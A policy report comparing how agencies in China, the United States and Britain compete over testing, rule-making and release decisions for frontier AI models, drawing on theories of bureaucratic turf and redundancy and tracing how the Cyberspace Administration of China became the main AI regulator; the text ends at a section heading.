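# Interagency competition over frontier AI safety in China, the United States and Britain

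## The agencies and what they are competing for

The governments of China, the United States and Britain each divide oversight of the most capable AI models among several agencies, some of which compete for more of the work while others try to avoid it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more expertise in testing such models than any other US office, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have done its testing only days before the decision, and its results seem to have had little influence on it. Anthropic, an interested party, wrote in *Redeploying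 Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers found the models' safeguards extraordinarily strong.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. As the technology advances, an agency responsible for frontier models keeps taking on new systems. It assesses them by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write the code to exploit it.

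Jurisdiction is an agency's legal or recognised authority over a subject. Turf is a looser term for the tasks, powers and budget that an agency regards as its own and defends against other agencies. An agency can have one without much of the other. CAISI's testing is turf, but the center has little jurisdiction over it, because the testing rests on voluntary agreements with developers and no statute sets out the center's responsibilities. By contrast, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had legal authority over exports of sensitive technology, but its AI work had mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. In June 2026 the bureau applied the same authority to an AI model.

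A subject can be both an overlap, which two or more agencies may act on, and a gap, which none is required to act on. Biological weapons are an example in the United States. CAISI has a mandate to evaluate models for biological risk, and the Energy Department's laboratories have the scientists, so at least two agencies may examine the subject. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, does not require either to do so. The voluntary review of new models that it set up centres on their ability to attack computer systems.

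### Five tasks

"Oversight" covers at least five jobs, and a government can give each to a different agency. The jobs are testing models, writing the rules that developers must follow or the standards they are expected to follow, permitting or stopping releases, punishing breaches, and representing the country in talks with foreign governments about AI oversight.

The jobs require different resources, which is one reason they end up in different agencies. Testing requires engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models. Writing rules requires a legal mandate, and imposing fines requires investigators and a procedure that will stand up in court. Stopping a release requires a power that can be used within days, because a developer can release a model to millions of users in an afternoon. Diplomacy depends a good deal on official rank.

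*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026 by the Asia Society, a New York research organisation, divides the field differently, into technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial-policy consequences, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. That division suits the paper's purpose of explaining why talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety may stall. But it mostly lists considerations that have to enter a decision, and it leaves out punishment. This report's five tasks are better suited to comparing what governments do to developers at home, because one can usually find out who performs them.

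### Scope, stringency and technical competence

If a contest between agencies matters, it should change the oversight itself, and there are three places to look.

Scope means which models and risks the oversight covers. Evidence of a change in scope should be a new threshold, a new risk in the text of a rule, or an agency's use of an existing power on something it used to leave alone. A statement of concern is not enough. In September 2025 two Chinese technical bodies published a risk framework that includes loss of human control over AI. The framework widened what officials study, but it widens the scope of oversight only if a rule or standard requires developers to test for that risk. In the United States, Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models that pass a capability threshold. The government keeps the benchmark behind that threshold classified, so officials could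 change the threshold without outsiders noticing.

Stringency means how much the oversight demands of developers and what happens if they refuse. Evidence of a change would be a voluntary step becoming mandatory, a longer review, a penalty, or a blocked release. On paper, China is far stricter. Its internet regulator requires registration and testing before a model reaches the public, whereas developers can refuse the US order's request for up to 30 days of access before release.

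Written rules can be misleading, however. The June restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime. This is usually called de facto licensing, a system that is voluntary in law but in which developers cannot in practice release a model without government consent. Detecting it requires watching what companies do, because a developer that holds back a finished model until an official agrees, when no law requires it to wait, is better evidence than anything in an executive order.

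Technical competence is an agency's ability to judge a model for itself, which depends on its staff, money, computing power and access to models. Budgets are the easiest of these to compare, though published estimates differ. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. An Associated Press report from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The loan probably accounts for most of the difference between the estimates.

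Funding measures only the agencies' resources, but the documents that developers publish with new models give a rough measure of what the agencies find. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, as Transformer points out. CAISI's own reports would be a better measure, because developers decide what their documents include. But in June 2026 administration officials told the center to stop publishing its reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

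An agency given a new task may also lack the competence to do it. The order made the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, a co-leader of the classified benchmark. Horizon notes that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director.

### Who claims what

The table lists the main agencies that claim a role in frontier AI safety. A claim may rest on a statute, a presidential order or habit, and other agencies may not accept it. The US entries draw mostly on Horizon, and the Chinese entries mostly on Asia Society and *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy. Sheehan warns that turf wars in Beijing are very hard for outsiders to understand.

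| Country | Agency | Original mission | Tasks it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | CAISI, now CAISSI (Commerce Department) | Testing advanced AI models | Testing; voluntary standards |
| US | Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Export controls | Stopping release; punishing breaches of export rules |
| US | Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordinating cybersecurity policy from the White House | Writing rules (it led much of the drafting of Order 14409) |
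| US | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence; security of classified networks | Testing; deciding which models count as "covered" |
| US | Treasury | Public finance; security of the financial sector | Testing (shares the benchmark); writing the voluntary framework; talks with China |
| US | CISA (Homeland Security) | Defence of civilian federal networks | Testing (shares the benchmark); cyber directives that bind agencies, not developers |
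| US | Energy Department and its laboratories | Nuclear weapons, energy, science | Testing for nuclear and radiological risk |
| US | State Department | Diplomacy | Speaking abroad |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control of online content and data | Writing binding rules; testing; permitting release; punishing breaches |
| China | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC | Technical standards | Writing standards, including those for tests |
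| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy | Industry standards; testing through its institutes; co-signing CAC rules |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Coordinating AI policy; co-signing rules |
| China | Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and strategy | Ethics principles; some speaking abroad |
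| China | Ministry of Public Security | Policing | Punishing breaches |
| China | Ministry of State Security | Intelligence | Testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | Speaking abroad |
| UK | AISI | Testing advanced AI models | Testing |
| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses AISI | Science and technology policy | Proposing rules; speaking abroad |
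| UK | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Cyber defence | Security guidance; work with AISI |
| UK | Regulators such as Ofcom (communications) and the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) | Enforcing the law in their own fields | Rules and penalties within those fields |

Co-signing, which appears in several Chinese rows, is the practice by which several ministries jointly issue a rule that one of them drafted.

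Five American agencies have a role in testing, and the NSA's director decides which models the order covers. BIS is the only American agency that has stopped a release, and it used a power that Congress wrote for exports. The order gives the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, only a consultative role, as the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes. China's CAC has a standing procedure for stopping releases. No British agency has a general power to approve or block a frontier model before release.

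The American rows also go out of date quickly. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. A month earlier the president had brought in a new claimant by picking Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). When two senators wanted a broader approach to AI safety, they wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

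### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the United States and China, where the agencies that know most about evaluation often lack regulatory or political authority. It says the agencies that have authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate a frontier model, and often have not used their authority within any broader policy process.

CAISI is the main American example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it can only make recommendations. The security agencies have power and can assess an adversary or a vulnerable network. Asia Society doubts that this skill prepares them to recognise an unexpected capability, interpret a benchmark result or judge how deployment conditions change the risk, all of which require regular contact with the developers.

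The gap between expertise and authority is probably narrower in cybersecurity, where the NSA has some of the government's strongest technical talent and now also decides which models the order covers. The Energy Department is another partial exception, having run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since April 2024. Agencies can also draw on each other's expertise. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, and a testing taskforce that CAISI leads had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The gap looks widest for biological risk and for models that escape human control, where no agency with real power has developed comparable skill in testing models.

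In China, by contrast, the CAC has authority and tests models or makes developers test them. By Sheehan's account, however, it has looked mainly for politically unacceptable content for most of the past five years. Expertise in evaluating more extreme dangers has developed elsewhere, in places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The China AI Safety and Development Association links several of these institutions, but it does no testing itself and has no formal power. The CAC's main gap is therefore in testing for the dangers that frontier models add. Sheehan sees the CAC and its subordinate bodies moving toward such testing over the past two years or so.

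The idea fits Britain only in part, and Asia Society does not extend it there. AISI resembles CAISI in having expertise but no direct regulatory power. Developers still give it access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI among the teams that attacked the model's safeguards before launch. AISI also appears to have more influence within its own government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director.

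Authority here therefore means both legal power and influence with senior leaders, and an agency can have one without the other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence involving the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and a former presidential adviser on AI, and Lutnick apparently had less influence. CAISI had neither kind of authority in June 2026. The CAC has both, since it writes binding rules and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

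## Why agencies fight over jurisdiction and what research says follows

Governments divided subjects among agencies long before frontier models existed. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies and contains about two and a half clauses that give more than one agency authority over the same activity. Researchers disagree about what agencies want from a shared subject and whether the public gains when two agencies want the same one. These questions are connected because an agency that wants credit will treat a partner differently than an agency that wants to be left alone would.

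### What agencies want

In the 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, the economist William Niskanen attributed agencies' fights over jurisdiction to money. In Niskanen's model, a legislature knows what an agency's service is worth but not what it costs to produce, and can't buy it from anyone else. The agency can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose that Q units of the service are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and that each unit costs c. The legislature would do best to buy (a − c)/(2b) units, the point at which one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. The agency's head wants the largest possible budget, so the agency supplies twice as much, (a − c)/b units, the point at which the whole service is worth only what it costs.

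A rival agency undermines this, because the legislature can then compare two offers. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) cites Niskanen for the point that competition makes agencies cheaper to monitor. A budget-seeking agency can therefore be expected to claim any new subject that brings money and try to keep other agencies out. It is less certain that the agency will end up doing too much. Chan and Mestelman's *Institutions, efficiency and the strategic behaviour of sponsors and bureaus* treats the legislature as strategic too, and finds that seemingly minor changes in the institutional setting could leave an agency producing too little.

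Niskanen's account has more trouble explaining why agencies turn work down, which the political scientist James Q. Wilson considered quite normal. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson argued that agencies prize autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs and few rivals or critics while they perform it. They welcome more money, but not if it comes with an unfamiliar task that they must share with several other agencies. In his account, agency heads look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to take over their own, distrust joint ventures, and avoid new tasks far from their core mission. Agencies protecting their turf may therefore all decline responsibility for a danger outside their core missions, where Niskanen would expect them to compete for it.

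Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of American drug regulation, emphasised reputation instead. He argued that an agency's power comes from what its audiences (legislators, courts, the press and the firms it regulates) believe it can do that others cannot. In *Friend or Foe?*, Busuioc combined this with Wilson's account of turf. She predicted that agencies will cooperate when doing so helps them perform their core task without weakening their claim to be unique. They will resist when a partner could take over that claim, and lose interest when the work has little to do with what their audiences judge them on.

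Busuioc tested the idea on two similar European Union agencies. Europol collects intelligence from national police forces, and Frontex organises joint operations among national border guards. Both work in areas where governments are reluctant to give up control, and neither can compel the national services to help. Yet the border guards cooperated and the police mostly did not. Up to 80% of the information that national liaison offices at Europol exchanged with each other reportedly bypassed its formal systems.

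The explanation is how each profession earns credit. Police officers gain standing by solving cases at home, so a force that gives its data to Europol risks having Europol solve the case instead. Border guards inside Europe's passport-free zone suffer from each other's failures, and joint operations help them avoid visible failures of their own. Europol tried to win the police over by publicising its successes, but by Busuioc's account this probably made matters worse.

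The evidence includes 21 interviews, and much of the testimony about why the police held back came from Europol's own staff, who had some interest in blaming others for protecting their turf. Another possible explanation is that border guards needed help and police forces didn't. Busuioc responds that when officials floated changes at Frontex that would have reversed the reputational benefit, the same border authorities began to show the same protectiveness as the police. This is good evidence, though it concerns proposed changes rather than actual ones.

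National leaders had repeatedly enlarged Europol's mandate and budget, but the officers who held the data did not share their leaders' support for the agency. Such habits have also persisted in counterterrorism. *Why Inter-Agency Operations Break Down*, a comparison of the United States with Britain, describes damaging turf battles among American security agencies more than 14 years after the attacks of September 2001.

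Chinese ministries bargain under different rules, which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described in *Policy Making in China*, a 1988 book about energy decisions such as the Three Gorges dam. A ministry cannot give orders to a ministry or province of the same rank. Whoever wants a decision has to win over everyone who could hold it up, or take the matter to a leader who outranks them all. Agencies therefore trade concessions for consent, and decisions come slowly and in pieces. Scholars call this "fragmented authoritarianism".

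Andrew Mertha revised this account in a 2009 article, *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, which compared three disputes over hydropower. Mertha argued that the rules of bargaining had survived but that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials from outside the core agencies could now take part. Their success depended on how they framed the issue. Opponents of a dam near the ancient Dujiangyan waterworks presented it as a threat to cultural heritage rather than a question about electricity, and the project stopped. If Mertha is right, an agency can strengthen its position by changing how others understand a risk. Both works predate Xi Jinping's leadership, which has concentrated a good deal of authority in party commissions, so how much bargaining remains has to be judged from the Chinese cases.

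### When two reviewers are worse than one

In 1969, Martin Landau defended duplication in government, which reformers have usually treated as waste. He argued from engineering that a system with two independent parts for the same job fails only when both parts fail. Freeman and Rossi give an example from offshore drilling. If the agency that oversees drilling fails to enforce its safety standards on a rig, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the fault.

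Adding a second reviewer can make a missed danger less likely, but it can also make one more likely if the reviewers rely on each other. In an invented example, two reviewers each miss a danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If each relies on the other and works less carefully, so that each misses it 60% of the time, both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which is worse than the 30% for one careful reviewer alone.

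Whether reviewers would really slacken depends on how burdensome they find careful work. Suppose each reviewer cares only that somebody catches the danger. If a reviewer works alone, taking care cuts the chance of a miss by 30 percentage points, from 60% to 30%. With a careless partner, the same effort cuts the chance that both miss by 18 points, from 36% to 18%. With a careful partner, it cuts that chance by only 9 points, from 18% to 9%. A reviewer's effort therefore achieves less when the partner is more careful. The table shows what follows, with the burden of care given as a share of the value of catching the danger.

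| Cost of taking care | One reviewer misses | Two reviewers both miss | What the two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | 30% | 9% | Both take care |
| 9% to 18% | 30% | 18% | One takes care, if they can settle which |
| 18% to 30% | 30% | 36% | Neither takes care |
| Above 30% | 60% | 36% | Neither takes care, and nor would one alone |

Overlap does harm only in the third row, where careful work is worth the effort to a reviewer with sole responsibility but not to one who shares it. A second reviewer helps when careful work takes little effort, and also when it takes so much that a lone agency would skimp on it anyway.

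Political scientists have developed more general models of this. Earlier work treated each agency's behaviour as fixed, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, let agencies choose their policies and effort. In this model, extra agencies help a politician whose aims differ from theirs, but help less if even one agency already shares the politician's aims. Several agencies can do worse than one when they leave the work to each other. Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, found a similar problem among legislators who oversee the same agency. Checking on the agency takes resources, and legislators learn from each other's checks because the results leak. Depending on the resources required, they may check less than would be best for them as a group.

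Careful reviewers who use the same test may also share its blind spots. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the two careful reviewers would both miss the danger 19.5% of the time, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent. With identical blind spots, they would do no better than one reviewer. Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear security is recommended to fund managers in Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*, goes further and argues that extra guards can make a site less secure.

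The free-riding argument is weakest in assuming that reviewers don't care who catches the danger. The police officers Busuioc studied cared a great deal. An agency that wants credit has a strong reason to work hard alongside a rival, but it also has a reason to withhold its findings. So free-riding should be worst where success brings little credit and failure can be blamed on someone else. Where success brings a lot of credit, agencies are more likely to duplicate work and hoard information.

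The firms under review bear costs too. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of public-private partnerships in China by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that contractors' regulatory compliance costs rose with redundancy among agencies, though not linearly.

### Why legislatures split authority

Legislatures keep giving agencies overlapping jurisdictions, even though overlap is awkward. Jacob Gersen argued in a 2006 article that they may do so on purpose. A legislature can give two agencies the same subject so that they compete, or it can deliberately leave a gap between their jurisdictions, which Gersen called "underlap". Each design has its own uses and drawbacks.

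Freeman and Rossi list several other motives. Members of Congress enlarge the agencies that their committees oversee, and splitting authority lets them claim credit for one agency's successes while blaming another for failures. It also makes capture more expensive, because an industry has to lobby several agencies. Freeman and Rossi adapt a more formal explanation from earlier work, in which the House, the Senate and the president bargain over car emissions. An environmental agency acting alone would set a stricter standard than all three could accept, and a transport agency alone would protect carmakers too much. Together, the agencies would probably settle on a standard in between that all three lawmakers prefer to no new rule.

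Some overlap is accidental. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority over vehicle emissions that overlapped with the highway-safety agency's authority over fuel economy. Accidental or not, overlap lasts because agencies and committees rarely give up a subject willingly. However, Jacobs warns in *The Statutory Separation of Powers* that the balance Congress strikes between agencies is unstable and that executive agencies in particular may try to expand their authority.

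Freeman and Rossi think merging agencies can create as many problems as it solves. They prefer coordination, through tools that vary greatly in strength. Consultation between agencies may be voluntary or required by law. The law may also require an agency to answer another's comments publicly, or to get the other's agreement before it acts. Agencies can sign agreements that divide up the work, or write a rule together, as the environmental and highway agencies eventually did for cars. The president can coordinate agencies through councils, White House policy offices and the review of draft regulations. Freeman had been a White House counsellor on energy and climate and had worked on several of the article's examples, which may partly explain her and Rossi's confidence in presidential leadership. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, points out that laws requiring coordination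 can instead blur accountability and insulate agencies from the president.

The 9% figure assumed that either reviewer could stop a dangerous product alone. If both have to agree before anyone acts, the product is stopped only when both find the danger, which two careful reviewers do 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time. It gets through the other 51%. But letting either reviewer stop a product also blocks more harmless ones. If each wrongly objects to 10% of harmless products, together they block 19%. The effect of a second agency on safety therefore depends on whether its agreement is needed to permit a product or to stop one. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) draws a related distinction between "either-or" enforcement, where either of two agencies may act, and "Mother-May-I" schemes, where one needs the other's permission.

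### Two supervisors for the same bank

Evidence about real agencies is hard to interpret because firms often have some choice of supervisor. If weak banks seek out lenient supervisors, a researcher cannot easily separate the effect of the leniency from the effect of the weakness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered US banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining under the Riegle Act of 1994. The supervisors alternate every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, whatever the bank's condition. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of its system, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

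Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, although both groups applied the same rules. Among banks that the Federal Reserve examined, the federal share of downgrades was 73%. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades, making 55% of the upgrades, so the average rating repeatedly moved up and down. The two groups differed most in the score for a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

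The banks responded to federal examinations by reporting more bad loans and holding more capital. They also earned lower returns, but their lending grew no more slowly. Their books had already begun to change in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. That would make the two supervisors' findings look more alike, so the true difference in strictness is probably somewhat larger than the measured one.

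The evidence that the stricter supervisor was right is weaker. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the bailout money from the 2008 crisis. For an individual bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between its federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress later. But lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random, and the researchers concede that a causal reading needs further assumptions. They also softened the abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* between 2013 and its publication in 2014. The published version states that inconsistency "may adversely impact" the effectiveness of regulation, while the 2013 version had no "may".

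Agarwal and colleagues made a second comparison that bears more directly on what happens when agencies share a job. State and federal supervisors had both overseen these banks continuously before they began taking turns. After the change, the banks received easier ratings than a matched group of similar banks whose federal supervision had not changed. Alternation spared the banks some red tape and weakened the stricter supervisor's influence.

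The strongest reason for state leniency was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by around half, so state supervisors were more lenient just when banks were likely to need attention. States that spent more of their supervisory budget on training, or employed more experienced examiners, came closer to the federal standard. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made a systematic difference. The evidence did not support the idea that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work there. Examiners in the stricter states moved into finance more often, perhaps because they were better examiners.

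Rotation applied only to banks with one of the two best ratings, most of them small, and examiners who take turns are not fighting over a bank. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets that failed in 2008, is an example of such a fight. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delayed corrective action, which resulted from inconsistent oversight by the FDIC and the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Part of the investigation's report is titled "OTS Turf War Against FDIC". This is a single case, but the bank was much larger than any in the statistical sample.

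### Predictions for frontier AI

These accounts lead to different expectations about oversight of frontier models. The table gives what each implies for scope, stringency and technical competence.

| If agencies mainly... | Scope | Stringency | Technical competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| seek budget | They claim every risk that brings money | No clear direction; agencies favour whatever needs more staff | Several agencies build similar testing teams |
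| guard autonomy | They stay close to their old missions and leave unfamiliar risks alone | Firm on familiar risks, weak on new ones | Experts stay where they are, and other agencies seldom use them |
| protect a reputation | They claim risks where success is visible | Strict where a failure would clearly be theirs | They test hard but withhold findings from each other |
| bargain for consent | Rules cover what every ministry can accept | Each signature weakens the draft, unless a leader intervenes | The drafting agency borrows expertise in return for concessions |
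| rely on each other | Wide on paper, narrow in practice | Nobody enforces the shared duty | Each tests less because others are testing |
| compete productively | It widens as one agency finds what another missed | It rises as each agency exposes the other's leniency | It rises, and findings circulate |

Several rows could be true at once, in different countries or for different risks. Whichever rows are true, the bank study predicts that the same rule will be stricter or looser depending on which agency applies it, and that an agency responsible for promoting an industry will be more lenient when the industry is struggling. The study also suggests that training and experience are better signs of competence than headcount or budget.

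*Turf wars in government administration* (Finke, 2020), a study of European Commission departments, offers a way to tell a turf contest from an ordinary division of labour. Finke reasoned that officials who care about the quality of policy will cooperate where their expertise is useful, while officials competing for turf will waste resources on contributions that protect their position. For frontier AI, a sign of a turf contest would be an agency that insists on a role in testing models but has few people who can test them, or one that leaves better-qualified colleagues out.

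None of this shows that competition over jurisdiction is the right explanation. If leaders' preferences matter more, the scope and stringency of oversight should change when a leader's priorities change, even if the agencies and their powers stay the same. If industry pressure matters more, the requirements that cost developers most should loosen, whichever agency is in charge. If sudden advances in capability drive oversight, governments with different agencies should tighten it at about the same time, soon after the same models appear. Competition over jurisdiction is most plausible where these three explanations predict one outcome and a different one occurred, for example where leaders and companies both wanted a single tester but the government ended up with several.

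## How the Cyberspace Administration of China became the main AI regulator

In 2021 three parts of the Chinese government were promoting different ways to govern AI, but only the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was writing rules that companies had to obey. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry (MIIT), was building tools to test and certify AI systems, and issued its first certificates, for facial recognition, that November. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) relied on ethics principles and asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up committees to apply them to their own work. Sheehan (2022), in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, judged that the CAC clearly had the upper hand but would probably need CAICT's tools to check whether companies could explain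 their algorithms.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had the early lead. It was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan, which included a timetable for regulating the technology, and an expert committee connected to the ministry published eight governance principles in 2019. In September 2021 the committee added norms calling for humans to keep control of AI systems and bear final responsibility for them (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). These norms are closer to current worries about frontier models than the main provisions of the first AI rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which required companies to "actively transmit positive energy". But unlike the CAC's rule, the norms were not binding.

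### From a news app to a registry

The CAC's involvement in AI began with Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. Its maker was ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm was making the choice. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces China's first binding AI rule back to this conflict.

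The CAC and the National Radio and Television Administration both had a claim to regulate this area. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao, a ByteDance app, for three weeks. The National Radio and Television Administration, which had summoned ByteDance separately, then permanently banned another of the company's apps.

Over the next three years the CAC pulled ahead by preparing rules. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in effect by CAICT, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a rival ministry's experts did much of the early technical work. Late that year it issued two regulations that touched on both subjects but left many of the requirements vague. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of legal problems to deal with by 2025. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them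 onto the list. By then it was the "go-to regulator" for both, and three rules followed.

| Rule | Draft | Final | What it covers | Use of the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | News feeds, rankings, prices, delivery workers' schedules | Creates it |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | Text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters | Repeats the duty and extends it to firms that supply the technology |
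| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | Chatbots and other generative services for the public | Refers back to the first rule |

The registry is an online database of algorithms. Under Article 24 of the first rule, a company whose recommendation service could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to register within ten working days of launch. The company had to report the type of algorithm and its uses, and attach its own security assessment. In *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) placed the registry among the earliest experiments with regulatory tools for AI.

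Article 17 of the generative AI rule required providers to file through the recommendation rule's existing system, with the same test of influence on public opinion. The CAC therefore already had a form, a database and contacts at the companies when it began regulating each new field. Any other ministry would have had to build its own or ask to use the CAC's. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to construct.

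The CAC also learned about the technology from the filings. Officials at the first meetings with companies reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details, and company representatives had to use metaphors to explain them. Some firms made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

Industry may have accidentally widened the CAC's remit. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term, along with a much broader definition that included generated text. Sheehan points out that regulators may have been planning a broad rule anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finalised the rule, which already covered most generative AI.

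CAC officials still thought the rule inadequate. Labels suit fake videos better than chatbot answers, and the rule did not cover services that work offline. The CAC published a new draft within five months. The sudden advance in capability explains why China wrote another rule in early 2023. The CAC was the agency to write it because it already had a rule on the subject, and a rival agency would have had to take the subject away from the CAC.

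### Why the CAC could win

The CAC has direct access to the leadership because it is the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair. MOST had access too, and wrote the first draft of an ethics document that the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2022. Access alone therefore can't explain why the CAC became the main regulator. The agencies also used their access differently, with the CAC preparing binding rules while MOST promoted internal ethics procedures at companies and research institutions.

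MOST even acquired a similar party connection in 2023, when it became the office of a revived party commission on science and technology. The reform gave it a sharper focus on planning and strategy, and according to Sheehan it has since been less involved in domestic regulation. MOST had led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields, but MIIT took the lead when the requirement became a final regulation in 2025.

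The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably became the main AI regulator largely because of its power over online content. It could already summon managers and have an app removed from stores, and the first AI problems that alarmed the party were about content. The Ministry of Science and Technology dealt mainly with research and development, so it was poorly suited to policing news feeds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology could certify a system, but it was a research academy, and the leaders of its parent ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had issued no policy of their own on trustworthy AI by the start of 2022.

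The CAC monitors and censors online discussion, so it was also quick to notice public anger. In September 2020 a magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights, and the article spread widely online. The first rule included a provision on the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by algorithm. Labour conditions had no clear connection to the CAC's mission, but people who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the provision was added because of the outcry.

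Leaders' preferences could explain much of this without any contest between agencies. Sheehan found no sign that Xi directed the AI rules in detail. But the party cared a great deal about controlling information, and the CAC, created for that purpose, would have been the natural choice even if no other agency had wanted the job. Both the CAC's ambition and the leadership's priorities made it likely to become the main regulator, so the outcome is weak evidence for either explanation over the other.

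### How a generative model gets approved

Companies originally dealt with the registry after launch, but for public chatbots it has become a check before launch. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced together how this works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, partly because the procedure kept changing.

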